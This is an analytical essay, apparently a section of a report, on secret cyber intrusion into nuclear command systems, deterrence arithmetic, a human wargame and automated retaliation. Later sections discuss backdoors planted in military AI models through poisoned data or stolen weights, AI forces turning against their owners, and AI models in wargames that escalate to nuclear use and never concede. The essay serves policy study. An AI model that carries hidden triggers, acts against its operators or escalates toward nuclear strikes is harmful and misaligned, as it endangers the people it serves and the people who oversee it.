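Nuclear weapons normally keep the two sides' estimates of a war close together, because both can see how much damage it would do. A secret intrusion into NC3 drives those estimates apart, because the attacker now expects to suffer much less in a war and the victim doesn't know it.

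### A crisis in numbers

The figures in this example are also invented. Two nuclear powers are in a standoff over something worth 10 to the attacker. Retaliation would mean a loss of 100 for the attacker, and backing down is worth 0. By the earlier deterrence inequality, an attack is worthwhile only if 10 is greater than p × 100, where p is the chance of retaliation, so any chance above 10 percent should deter the attacker. The attacker has secretly disabled most of the victim's command system.

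| | What the victim believes | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that retaliation would work | 95 percent | 5 percent |
| Attacker's expected loss from retaliation | 95 | 5 |
| Attacker's expected result from attacking | 10 − 95 = −85 | 10 − 5 = +5 |
| What the attacker should do | Back down | Attack if the victim will not yield |

A deal is possible because the attacker would accept anything above 5, and a victim that knew the truth would give up that much, or even the whole 10, to avoid a nuclear attack it could not answer. But the victim thinks the attacker would lose 85 by fighting, so it offers nothing and waits for the attacker to give way.

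The attacker cannot correct the mistake. If it only announces that it has disabled the victim's forces, it sounds like a bluff. If it proves the claim, the victim repairs the damage, the chance of retaliation returns to 95 percent, and the attacker has to back down without gaining anything. So it keeps quiet and holds firm. It may also feel pressure to act quickly, since its access is unlikely to last once a war begins.

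The compromise matters here because the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 10 percent threshold. If the attacker had reduced the chance of retaliation only to 50 percent, the victim would still be badly wrong about its own forces, but the expected loss from attacking would exceed the gain by 40 and deterrence would hold.

A loss of 100 is also too low for a nuclear war over a stake worth 10. If the loss from retaliation would be 1,000, even a 5 percent chance of it means an expected loss of 50, and a deliberate attack makes no sense. The argument still works in a weaker form, because Gartzke and Lindsay are mainly concerned with brinkmanship, which depends on how much risk of war each side will accept. The attacker should accept a risk of war no higher than the stake divided by the expected loss from retaliation, or G ÷ (p × L). This assumes that the victim yields if there is no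 war, and that the attacker would gain the stake in a war too. With the victim's forces intact, the limit is 10 ÷ 950, or about 1 percent. With them disabled, it is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent.

The victim therefore expects its rival to back down when the risk of war reaches about 1 percent, and keeps pushing when the rival doesn't. This makes war more likely, even though neither government ever decides to start one.

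### What happens if the victim finds out

How a crisis goes depends on whether the attacker got in, whether the victim detects anything, and whether it can repair what it finds. Gartzke and Lindsay combine these into a table of outcomes. In the cases where the attacker did not get in, "detected" means a false alarm.

| | Forces not compromised | Forces compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing detected | Deterrence | War |
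| Detected but not repaired | Bluff, or use-or-lose | Coercion, or use-or-lose |
| Detected and repaired | Spiral | Spiral |

When there is no intrusion and no alarm, both sides correctly believe that retaliation would work, and deterrence holds. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this where the defender can keep rivals out or discourage them from trying, as is perhaps true of the United States and Russia today. But the history of CANOPY WING makes them doubt it even for those two countries.

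The worked example is a case of "War", a label that means a higher risk of war, not a certainty. To the victim, this situation looks exactly like successful deterrence, because in both cases the screens are normal and the tests find no faults. A network with no visible problems is therefore poor evidence that the deterrent works.

If the victim discovers an intrusion that it can't repair in time, the attacker no longer has a reason to hide it and can use it to demand concessions. The victim may accept because it now knows that it is weak. Gartzke and Lindsay expect such opportunities to be brief and think the attacker would need to back its demands with visible forces, such as troops on alert. Even then, the victim could go back on the deal once its systems work again.

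Or the victim might fire the weapons it expects to lose. Gartzke and Lindsay think the pressure to launch would be strongest when the victim has found only part of the intrusion, and it may then be rushing to use weapons the attacker has already disabled. Lindsay notes in the 2019 paper that launching would not be strictly rational, because bad news about the military balance and the prospect of further retaliation should make negotiation more attractive.

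False alarms can have similar effects. A government's detection software may report a compromise that never happened, or a rival may plant misleading clues. A government that believes the false alarm might launch, or it might give way to a rival that has no real advantage (the "bluff" in the table).

Repairing the damage restores the military balance, and both sides again agree on it. But the victim now believes its rival was preparing to disarm it, which can feed a spiral of hostility in the current crisis or a later one. That belief may be wrong. Lindsay points out that spying on a network uses the same methods as preparing to sabotage it, and that a rival might even break in to check that the victim's deterrent is reliable.

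Lindsay also describes a danger in later crises. A government that backs down after finding its NC3 compromised will strengthen its defenses. If it enters another crisis, it will be harder to intimidate because it has already taken hacking into account and decided to run the risk.

The table covers one attacker and one victim, but the victim might also have broken into the attacker's systems. If each side had secretly disabled the other's forces, each would trust its own deterrent and dismiss the other's. Gartzke and Lindsay do not analyze this scenario, but by their reasoning it should be the worst case, since neither side would see any need to yield.

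### Why unequal rivals worry them most

Gartzke and Lindsay consider a crisis between a strong state and a weak one the most dangerous, and give the United States against North Korea and Israel against Iran as examples. The strong state is more likely to succeed in hacking its opponent's nuclear command and control, and the weak state is less likely to notice. A small arsenal also gives the attacker a more realistic hope that hacking and military strikes together would leave little to retaliate with. The weak state may still go to the brink of nuclear war because it believes that a few working weapons will force its opponent to stop.

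The stronger state wants secret access as insurance in case deterrence fails, but having that access makes deterrence more likely to fail. Gartzke and Lindsay think most countries would hesitate to hack American NC3 because of the United States' reputation for skill in cyber operations. That leaves the United States as the most likely attacker, so its advantage makes a crisis more dangerous.

China would be more likely than North Korea to detect an intrusion. A US-China crisis could therefore end in coercion, a rushed launch or a spiral of escalation, as well as in war caused by a hidden compromise. India and Pakistan each have weaknesses that might tempt the other to attack, but perhaps neither has the skill to exploit them. Gartzke and Lindsay think deterrence between those two is only slightly less secure than between two strong powers, at least as far as hacking is concerned.

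These comparisons are deductions from general reputations for hacking and defense, because the real state of each country's access is secret. They are also hard to reconcile with an assumption elsewhere in the paper. Gartzke and Lindsay set aside differences in arsenal size, reasoning that both sides could see them and would take them into account, but one of their main reasons for worrying about North Korea is its small arsenal.

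North Korea's position has also changed. In 2016, *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* credited it with about a dozen bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them. It has since tested intercontinental missiles, and the more missiles it has, the more an attacker would need to disable. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, cites a 2022 North Korean law that threatens preemptive nuclear war if an attack on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon". The law makes an intrusion more dangerous only if North Korea discovers it.

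### How sure would an attacker be?

The worked example assumes that the attacker knows its operation will succeed. In practice, the attacker would have to rely on access it had never been able to use in a real war. The chance of retaliation is 5 percent if the operation works and still 95 percent if it doesn't. If q is the chance that it works, the overall chance of retaliation is 0.95 − 0.9q, which drops below 10 percent only when q is above about 94 percent.

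Few honest planners could offer that much confidence, because it is hard to rehearse an attack on a secret system and to predict how the enemy's staff would work around it. Lower confidence makes the effect on brinkmanship much smaller. If retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000 and the attacker thought its operation had an even chance of working, it should accept about a 2 percent risk of war, compared with 1 percent if it had no access and 20 percent if it were certain the operation would work.

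Schneider argues that a network with many small nodes and alternative routes leaves an attacker uncertain how much damage an attack would do and how long it would last, which weakens the case for a deliberate first strike. The effects of attacking a network built around a few large hubs are easier to predict. American early warning now draws on many different sensors, but their data goes to a few processing centers, and only a few command nodes can order a launch. Schneider considers the command nodes the hardest targets to attack successfully and the most dangerous to lose.

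Schneider also identifies a drawback of keeping nuclear networks separate from conventional ones. Separation makes an enemy fighting a conventional war less likely to hit a nuclear system by mistake, but it also makes an attacker who wants to disable the nuclear system more confident of having found the right target.

Attackers may be less cautious than these calculations suggest they should be. Lindsay also lists the danger of an attacker that overrates its own operation. If it thinks the chance of retaliation is 5 percent when it is really 95, it will stand just as firm as an attacker with real access, and nuclear retaliation will very likely follow. Schneider reports that wargame research points to the same danger when a cyber weapon threatens a country's second strike. Such overconfidence can cause a war even if nobody can hack NC3, so the difficulty of hacking only partly answers the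 argument.

The lack of direct evidence is a more basic problem. Schneider complains that far too much writing on cyber operations and nuclear stability depends on "unfounded hypotheses" about what hackers can do and how leaders would respond. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* is open to this criticism because its argument is deduced from a theory of war, and no known crisis has followed the path it describes. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the effect as only a slight increase in an already tiny risk.

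The record of past cyber operations is weak evidence against Gartzke and Lindsay's concern. Researchers have found that these operations rarely lead to more violence, but most of them had nothing to do with nuclear forces or a nuclear crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations can be stabilizing because they give leaders nonlethal options that are less threatening than bombs, but that in an acute crisis the same capabilities create more chances for provocation and miscalculation.

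### Secrets that an attacker can afford to reveal

An attacker can sometimes disclose its access to a system without losing it. Gartzke and Lindsay mention hidden hardware that an attacker could activate by radio and the victim could not quickly remove, and they note that an attacker may have several routes into a system. In those cases, the attacker can reveal part of its advantage and keep the rest.

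Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal*, which looks at secret military capabilities more generally, finds that states are more likely to reveal one if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may not be able to counter it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes their work as a challenge to what they regard as conventional wisdom about disclosing such capabilities. The Cold War provides some support for this finding. Gartzke and Lindsay themselves report that the United States let the Soviet Union know that it could sink missile submarines and hit mobile missiles, without revealing how it could do so.

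This objection narrows the argument without refuting it. An attacker with durable access can prove its advantage, so the crisis can move from "war" to "coercion" in the table, where at least both sides know the facts. The original danger remains when access is powerful but easy to remove. An attacker with durable access might still hide it if surprise would be worth more in a war than a threat would be in a negotiation.

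The same Cold War history casts doubt on the argument's starting point. If the United States could sink Soviet missile submarines, the Soviet Union was relying on a deterrent weaker than it looked until it learned of this. That weakness would have existed without any hacking, yet no nuclear war followed. A likely reason is that Soviet forces were so large and varied that, even without the submarines, the chance of retaliation would have been far higher than deterrence required. Hacking is a greater threat because a flaw in a common command system could affect submarines, bombers and land-based missiles at once.

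### A victim that allows for hacking

The victim in the worked example never asks why its rival is so calm, but a more suspicious government might. Suppose it thinks there is a chance c that the attacker has secretly disabled its forces, and that it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear attack. If it refuses to concede, its expected loss is c × 1,010, including the stake of 10. If it gives up half the stake, it loses 5. Conceding is therefore better when c is above about 0.5%.

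So the argument needs a victim that is almost certain it has not been hacked. The 95 percent in the example has to reflect ordinary unreliability, such as missiles that fail to start, and the victim assumes the attacker's estimate of that would be similar. Once the victim considers that the attacker may know something it doesn't, the attacker's refusal to back down becomes evidence that the victim has been hacked.

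Gartzke and Lindsay partly accept this. They write that nuclear powers will gradually realize that rivals may have compromised their forces, and that this fear may make them more careful. But they expect countries whose forces really are compromised to underestimate the problem. A suspicious government also has a good reason not to concede, because if it gave up half of the stake to any rival that stood firm, rivals with no access would learn to stand firm too.

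Awareness of the problem has spread since 2016, and NTI has told the American government to assume that its systems may already be compromised. A major power whose systems are hacked is therefore less likely to be completely unsuspecting. But a general warning doesn't give a leader an estimate of the probability of compromise that they would act on in a crisis, especially when their own military reports that everything is working.

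### Does the argument hold for forces run by AI?

Gartzke and Lindsay do not discuss AI-operated forces, so applying their argument to such forces is an inference. Their argument assumes that a country can display its deterrent without weakening it, which is much less true of AI. A government can show a rival how many drones or uncrewed submarines it has, but how well they would fight depends on their software, and a rival that watches the software at work can learn to beat it. The rival could record how the drones search, dodge and choose targets, then train its own systems against that behavior. If it had a copy of the model, it could look for inputs that confuse the model.

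An article in War on the Rocks similarly contrasts missile tests, which can make a threat more credible, with public demonstrations of cyber capabilities, which can make it less credible. An AI-operated force would probably fall between the two. If it carried nuclear warheads, some of the old transparency would remain, because one drone that got through could destroy a city. A conventional force would need many of its drones to get through, so a rival's countermeasures would matter more.

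Green and Long's conditions suggest when an owner might still be able to show its force. A country with several independently developed models could reveal how one of them fights and keep the others secret. A country that relied on overwhelming numbers might not care if a rival studied its tactics. Neither display would prove that the models were free of backdoors.

Without transparency, the safest case in the table, where nobody has broken in, is no longer safe. Nuclear deterrence holds in that case because both sides have roughly the same estimate of what retaliation would do. But the owner of an AI-operated force might put the chance of successful retaliation at 80 percent based on private tests, while its rival, trusting its own jamming and decoys, puts it at 5 percent. They are then in the same standoff as in the worked crisis, although nobody has hacked anything.

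Moderately low confidence in AI forces does not solve the problem of hidden compromise. Schneider, writing about nuclear networks, gives some reason to expect owners to have low confidence. Intelligence centers increasingly use algorithms that their operators don't fully understand, and even small manipulations of data could lead the operators to distrust everything they receive. But in the worked crisis, an owner that believed its retaliation had a 40 percent chance of working would still expect an attacker to lose 30 by fighting, so it would still refuse to yield. Low confidence prevents the standoff only if it is close to the 10 percent line, and an owner with so little confidence hardly has a deterrent.

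Hidden compromise therefore probably matters more for AI-operated forces, because rivals have fewer ways to correct a false estimate of them. Rivals can count missiles and watch test launches, and most of what they learn stays true for years. But an AI model can change with every update, and neither side can safely show the other the evidence for its own estimate. A country that kept a separate and visible nuclear arsenal would be an exception, because a rival that might be wrong about its AI-operated forces could still be sure of its missiles.

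Whether the attacker would trust its own access depends on how it got in. An outsider that had planted poisoned documents on the web might never find out whether the backdoor survived the rest of training. An attacker that had stolen the finished weights could test the backdoor on an exact copy as often as it liked, a far better rehearsal than anyone could arrange for a foreign missile system. But the copy would go out of date as the original was retrained. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker starts out certain and each retraining has a 2 percent chance of destroying the backdoor. After three rounds, its confidence falls just below the 94 percent required in the example crisis.

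The cyber commitment problem may be weaker for AI backdoors than for ordinary hacking, because knowing about a backdoor does not necessarily let the owner remove it. In *Sleeper Agents*, standard safety training did not reliably remove backdoors. An attacker with several triggers could reveal one to the owner by making a drone misbehave, and keep the others secret. The owner could block the trigger it had seen, revert to an older model or ground the whole force, but it could not be sure of a quick repair. Such a crisis would be closer to coercion than to a war that starts because the owner does not know its force is compromised.

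Use-or-lose pressure would also work differently, because if a government discovered a backdoor in its drones and launched them early, they could end up fighting for the other side.

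## Suspected compromise: how doubt about one's own forces affects decisions

Unlike the unsuspecting victim that worried Gartzke and Lindsay, a government that suspects an intrusion but cannot confirm it has to get through a crisis knowing that its weapons might fail. Unal and Lewis called this "the dilemma of not knowing" and expected it to affect nuclear doctrine and military decisions. False claims of tampering, which worried Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, could create the same doubt without any intrusion.

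In 1987 Ashton Carter, a future US defense secretary, warned that the superpowers could fear for their command systems so much that they would "take seriously the need to strike first". Schneider and colleagues found almost no sign of this in their wargame with 580 players. Players who learned that an enemy could switch off their nuclear weapons mostly reported being more cautious about using them. But many of their teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. The teams that thought they could switch off the enemy's weapons took the biggest risks.

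### What an alarm or a clean test should change

How much a government should doubt its forces depends on what it believed beforehand and how good its tests are. Suppose, with invented figures, that it puts the chance of compromise at 5 percent. Its inspectors have a test that catches 80 percent of real compromises but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of sound systems. For 1,000 such systems, the results would be:

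| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

After an alarm, the chance of compromise is 40 out of 135, or about 30 percent. After a clean result, it is 10 out of 865, or about 1.2 percent. An alarm makes compromise about six times as likely as before, but it is still more likely to be false than true.

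A second test helps if it works differently from the first. If an independent test with the same error rates came back clean after the alarm, the chance of compromise would fall to about 9 percent, which is still higher than before any testing. If it also raised an alarm, the chance would be about 77 percent. Repeating the same test adds much less, since malware that escaped it once would probably escape it again.

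Even a 1.2 percent chance of compromise may be uncomfortably high. In the standoff worked out for Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, a government was better off conceding half of what was at stake once it put the chance that its forces were compromised above about 0.5 percent.

The same arithmetic limits what a rival can achieve with a false claim. A bare boast should barely raise a careful government's suspicion, because a rival with real access usually keeps quiet about it. If the rival instead published a genuine design document, and rivals with access were four times as likely to do this as rivals without it, suspicion would rise from 5 percent to about 17 percent. The document might have come from ordinary spying, so the rival could create this doubt without having planted anything.

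Doubt on this scale would not destroy a nuclear deterrent. If retaliation works 95 percent of the time with sound forces and 5 percent of the time with compromised ones, a government that has just seen an alarm should expect its retaliation to work about 68 percent of the time. In the earlier example, any chance above 10 percent was enough to deter. But a leader told of a 30 percent chance that the enemy controls the launch system may not reason this way, so experiments with people are useful.

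### How the 2023 wargame worked

Schneider and colleagues ran the game between 2018 and 2020 at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, in several countries and online. About 71 percent of the players were American, and roughly one in six was an expert on nuclear weapons. The players included students and a former head of state.

The players formed 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of Our State, which had a dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbor, Other State. In the uprising scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in a border region, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the invasion scenario, Other State invaded Our State, mobilized its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

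Every team also received two handouts. One stated whether Our State had an exploit, a way to attack Other State's NC3. The exploit had a high probability of success and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The other stated whether Our State had a vulnerability, meaning that, according to intelligence reports, Other State had the same kind of access to Our State's NC3, and it was unclear how to fix this. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither.

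The experiment was designed to compare three predictions. If fear of losing the weapons leads to early use, teams with only a vulnerability should be the most likely to launch. If uncertainty leads to restraint, those teams should launch less often than teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability. If misplaced certainty is the main danger, teams with an exploit should be the most aggressive.

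Teams chose from 16 actions, such as sanctions, air attacks and nuclear attack, and wrote a plan explaining their choices. Players then answered a survey individually. Nobody played Other State, so the teams never saw a response to their plans.

### Why the exploit was more dangerous than the vulnerability

No team launched nuclear weapons in the uprising scenario. In the invasion scenario about 9 percent did, and all of them had an exploit.

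| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert (uprising) | 41 percent | 38 percent | 28 percent | 28 percent |
| Used their exploit (invasion) | 82 percent | 92 percent | Had none | Had none |
| Launched nuclear weapons (invasion) | 21 percent | 11 percent | 0 | 0 |

Nuclear alerts were much more common in the invasion scenario, where 81 percent of all teams went on alert. Almost 90 percent of the teams with an exploit did so, while the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to.

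Each group had only about two dozen teams in that scenario, so the 21 percent and 11 percent are about five teams and three teams. The difference between those two groups could easily be chance. It is harder to attribute the difference between teams with an exploit and teams without one to chance, because if the exploit had made no difference, there would have been less than a 1 percent chance that all eight launches came from teams with an exploit.

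Players most often wrote that they had used the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch. Many also considered it less escalatory than bombing, partly because it was covert. But it often enabled more violence. In the invasion scenario, 43 teams wrote about counterforce, attacks meant to disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to do this by hacking NC3, 19 planned to combine hacking with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four left hacking out. One team with only an exploit planned to hack the enemy's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. The alerts seem to have been partly a precaution against the retaliation such plans might provoke.

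Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were overconfident in the exploit. The two handouts used nearly the same cautious wording, yet players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the enemy's. Some teams planned to patch their vulnerability even though nobody knew how. But the exploit handout gave a high probability of success, and players had no reason to disbelieve it, which weakens this evidence. A better sign of overconfidence is that a little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their invasion plans anyway.

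AI could make this overconfidence worse. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) argues that AI advisers may lead decision-makers to overestimate how vulnerable an enemy's nuclear infrastructure is to a first strike. This is a prediction, but the wargame suggests that people are easily persuaded of such vulnerability.

### How much restraint the vulnerability caused

Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the uprising scenario and 48 percent in the invasion scenario said it had made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. One wrote of "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". No team's plan cited fear of the vulnerability as a reason for a nuclear launch.

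These answers support the predictions by Chatham House and NTI that suspected hacking would damage confidence, but not the idea that lost confidence leads straight to a launch. Players held back for different reasons. Some wanted to avoid a nuclear war with an enemy that had an advantage. Another said the team had not expected to be able to launch at all, which is closer to resignation than to caution and might not last if the weapons seemed to work again.

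The teams' actions are weaker evidence of restraint than the survey answers. Vulnerable teams never launched nuclear weapons, but neither did teams with no exploit or vulnerability, so the vulnerability could not have reduced the launch rate. In the uprising scenario, the two groups went on nuclear alert equally often. The game is therefore good evidence that fear of hacking did not cause nuclear launches, but only modest evidence that it prevented any.

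The vulnerability did not always restrain cyberattacks, either. In the uprising scenario, 45 percent of teams with only an exploit used it, about twice the rate among teams that also had a vulnerability. In the invasion scenario, teams with both were the more likely to use the exploit. One such team wrote that it must assume its own NC3 was compromised and would therefore attack Other State's NC3 to buy time. This is a kind of use-or-lose reasoning applied to a cyber weapon, and the attack would look to Other State like preparation for a nuclear first strike.

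The design of the game also limits what it can show about doubt:

- Teams with the vulnerability had a specific intelligence report about a serious flaw, which is much stronger than a vague suspicion. Teams without it received an assurance that no real leader could have.
- With only one move in each scenario, nobody had to decide what to do as missiles actually began dropping off the network, when the pressure to launch might be greatest.
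- The two countries were equally strong, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay worried most about unequal rivals. At least 40 percent of players thought that facing a stronger or a weaker enemy would have made them use cyber operations more.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately described an unusually powerful cyber weapon, one unlikely to exist unless a country had built a very centralized NC3 with few backups. If that weapon did not frighten players into launching first, a milder, more realistic threat probably wouldn't have either.

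### Giving the launch decision to commanders or machines

Many vulnerable teams tried to make retaliation possible without the suspect command system. Some chose predelegation, and others wanted to automate the launch. Schneider and colleagues do not count these teams, so it is unclear how common each choice was. In the clearest example, a team with both an exploit and a vulnerability planned to let lower commanders retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and to tell Other State about this arrangement.

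The announcement was partly meant for the enemy. An exploit that blocks the leader's order is less useful if the missiles can launch without one, so the announcement might persuade the enemy not to rely on the exploit. But letting missiles launch without the leader's order increases the risk of accidental or unauthorized launch. The precautions that leaders take against hacking may therefore still increase the risk of nuclear war.

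The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, for a similar purpose. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked once someone had activated it. A network of sensors monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it did not, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Unal and Lewis cite a retired Russian missile forces colonel who said that the system was not fully automated even during the Cold War and that only its crew could carry out the launch order.

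Perimeter thus combined automation with predelegation. An intruder who only cut the link to Moscow would not have triggered it, because the sensors also had to detect an explosion. The wargame team that authorized retaliation for an attack on NC3 alone had no such safeguard. Under its plan, a commander might have mistaken an accident like the 2010 missile failure in Wyoming for an attack and started a nuclear war.

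Attackers would have to account for dead-hand systems. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that blinding an adversary's algorithms could trigger one. An attacker trying to disable its enemy quietly could cause the retaliation it wanted to prevent.

### Does automation make a threat more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could also be attractive because leaders struggle to make suicidal threats believable. The fact that a threat is suicidal does not affect a computer's decision unless someone has programmed it to. Automating the launch is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken.

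Survey experiments in Britain tested this. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO forces there use missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents read either that Vladimir Putin had ordered the military to launch in that case or that an AI system would do so automatically. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat.

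| Respondents | Chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No clear difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference; about 39 percent for both | About 9 points lower with automation | No clear difference |

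In the first public survey, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary one. The second survey used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

Members of Parliament backed down more often when the threat was automated, even though they did not think it more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The data do not directly support either explanation. The experiments show that automation can make a threat more effective, but not reliably, and many respondents were willing to defy Russia whether or not the threat was automated.

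Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys also leave out the problem that would lead a government that doubts its own forces to automate. Respondents knew that the system was switched on and had no reason to think anyone had hacked it. A rival that had secretly disabled the system would not find the threat credible, however much it frightened everyone else. Schwartz and Horowitz do list hacking among the dangers of automation, since an intruder might start a war or block retaliation.

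A government could adopt a system to protect its second strike and later use it for aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Dead Hand "fundamentally *defensive*", unlike the threat in their Estonian scenario. They note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American version to deter nuclear attacks. A neighboring country would have trouble telling whether a new system was meant for defense or aggression.

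Leaders may be less willing to give up control than the wargame players, who did not have to worry during a three-hour game that the commanders they empowered would stage a coup. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially reluctant to delegate important decisions, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. However, the Soviet leadership built Perimeter even though it was also authoritarian.

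### What allies would believe

A country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons knows even less about their condition than their owner does. Unal and Lewis expected nuclear guarantees to become less reliable if an adversary could hack the weapons behind them. They also expected more allies to question those guarantees as evidence of cyber insecurity came out. Alliances can also add to the problem, as in NATO, whose 29 members at the time had to share information despite their clashing approaches to cybersecurity.

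Doubt about a country's weapons can undermine its guarantee to an ally before it undermines deterrence of attacks on the country itself. A rival may be sure that the country would retaliate for an attack on its own cities, but not that it would risk those cities for an ally. Suppose the rival sees a 12 percent chance that the country would take that risk. If the weapons would work 95 percent of the time, the overall chance of retaliation is 11.4 percent, just above the 10 percent needed to deter in the earlier example. If the rival learns of an alarm and lowers its estimate of the weapons' reliability to 68 percent, the overall chance falls to about 8 percent, and the guarantee no longer deters. An attack on the country's own cities would still be deterred, because the rival would expect a 68 percent chance of retaliation.

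There is little direct evidence of how allies would react to suspected hacking, and Schneider and colleagues left allies out of their scenarios. Research on other sources of doubt suggests that a technical scare would add to existing worries, which inspecting the missiles would not resolve. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* summarizes work by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, who found that polarization among the American public lowers foreign trust in the United States, whichever party is in power.

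Automating retaliation to reassure allies might not work either. The British public thought an automated Russian system was more likely to launch by accident, and people in allied countries might feel the same about a friendly one. If the forces were operated by AI, an ally that bought its drones from the guarantor could also have the same backdoor in its own forces, and might wonder whether the guarantor had put it there.

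### When the AI itself is under suspicion

Some of these findings probably carry over to AI-operated forces better than others. The danger from overconfident attackers should carry over best, because it depends on what attackers believe about their own tools, not on the kind of force they are attacking. A government with a backdoor into its rival's drones would have the same temptation to combine it with air strikes. It might also have better grounds for confidence than the wargame players did, if it had tested the backdoor on a stolen copy of the model.

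Automation would be a much poorer remedy. It helps a government that distrusts its command link but trusts its weapons. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the link has failed and, independently, a 30 percent chance that the force's software has. Retaliation that needs both has a 49 percent chance of working. If the force can act without the link, the chance rises to 70 percent, but no further, because automation doesn't fix the software. If the government doubted only the software, automation would not make retaliation any more likely to work, and it would remove the people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

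Predelegation has a similar problem. In a nuclear force, the authority goes to human officers who can judge the situation. A force run almost entirely by AI has few such officers, so giving authority to the lower levels would mostly mean giving it to the suspect software. A government that distrusted its AI would instead want to return control to crewed weapons and simple radios. One wargame player wrote that the vulnerability encouraged a move to analog nuclear command. But a government that does not know whether the fault is in the link or the software has reason both to give the force more freedom, in case the link is bad, and to give it less, in case the software is.

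The restraint that players reported may not carry over to AI-operated forces, because their handout described a fault that would only stop their weapons from working. Missiles that may not launch do no harm in their silos, so a worried government can wait. An AI-operated force could also attack its owner, so waiting would also be dangerous.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a loyal force gives its owner a benefit of 1 by deterring attack, while a disloyal one would do its owner harm of 9. If d is the chance of disloyalty, keeping the force on duty makes sense only while 1 − d is greater than 9d, which means d must be below 10 percent. If the worst a faulty force could do were fail to respond, the harm would be 0 and the owner could keep it on duty however much they doubted it.

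With the test described earlier, this owner would keep its force on duty at the initial suspicion of 5 percent but ground it after a single alarm, even though most alarms are false. A rival that raised suspicion to 17 percent by publishing a stolen document would also get the force grounded, without touching its software. False claims of tampering could therefore take an AI-operated force out of service.

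Grounding a suspect drone force creates its own danger, because it removes the chance of retaliation that even unreliable missiles would preserve. A rival that noticed might attack before the owner had finished its checks. Fearing this, the owner might keep the grounding secret and bluff, or turn early to other weapons it still trusted. If those were nuclear, doubt about a conventional AI force could make nuclear war more likely.

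Players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons may also have mattered more than their doubts. In the invasion scenario, 85 percent of teams ordered air attacks and 78 percent ordered attacks at sea. If an AI-operated force carried only conventional weapons, its owner might use it as readily as the players used their aircraft, because the nuclear taboo would not add to any doubts about the force.

A government would also find it harder to learn how good its tests were. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, explains that people can in principle check whether a model has correctly identified an enemy vehicle, and retrain it if it has not. Language models that analyze intelligence or plan operations are harder to check, because there may be no agreed right answer to compare a war plan with. Inspectors could therefore struggle to establish what share of disloyal planning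 models a test catches. Some owners may also fail to become suspicious when they should. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* warns of complacency and automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, among people who use AI to support decisions.

### Wargames with AI since 2025

Recent wargames have mostly examined how AI behaves in a crisis. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI models play each other in simulated nuclear crises. According to the college's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, 95 percent of the games included the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini generally treated these weapons as one more military option, while GPT-5.2 was somewhat more reluctant. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* adds that the models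 never chose any of the eight options for giving ground, although all-out nuclear war happened only by accident.

That 95 percent can't be compared directly with the 9 percent of human teams that launched in the invasion scenario, because the games had different rules and situations. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which reports a separate game with AI players, concludes that the cause of such escalation is still unknown. But Payne's results are a reason not to assume that an AI planner would react to a suspected vulnerability as cautiously as the human players did.

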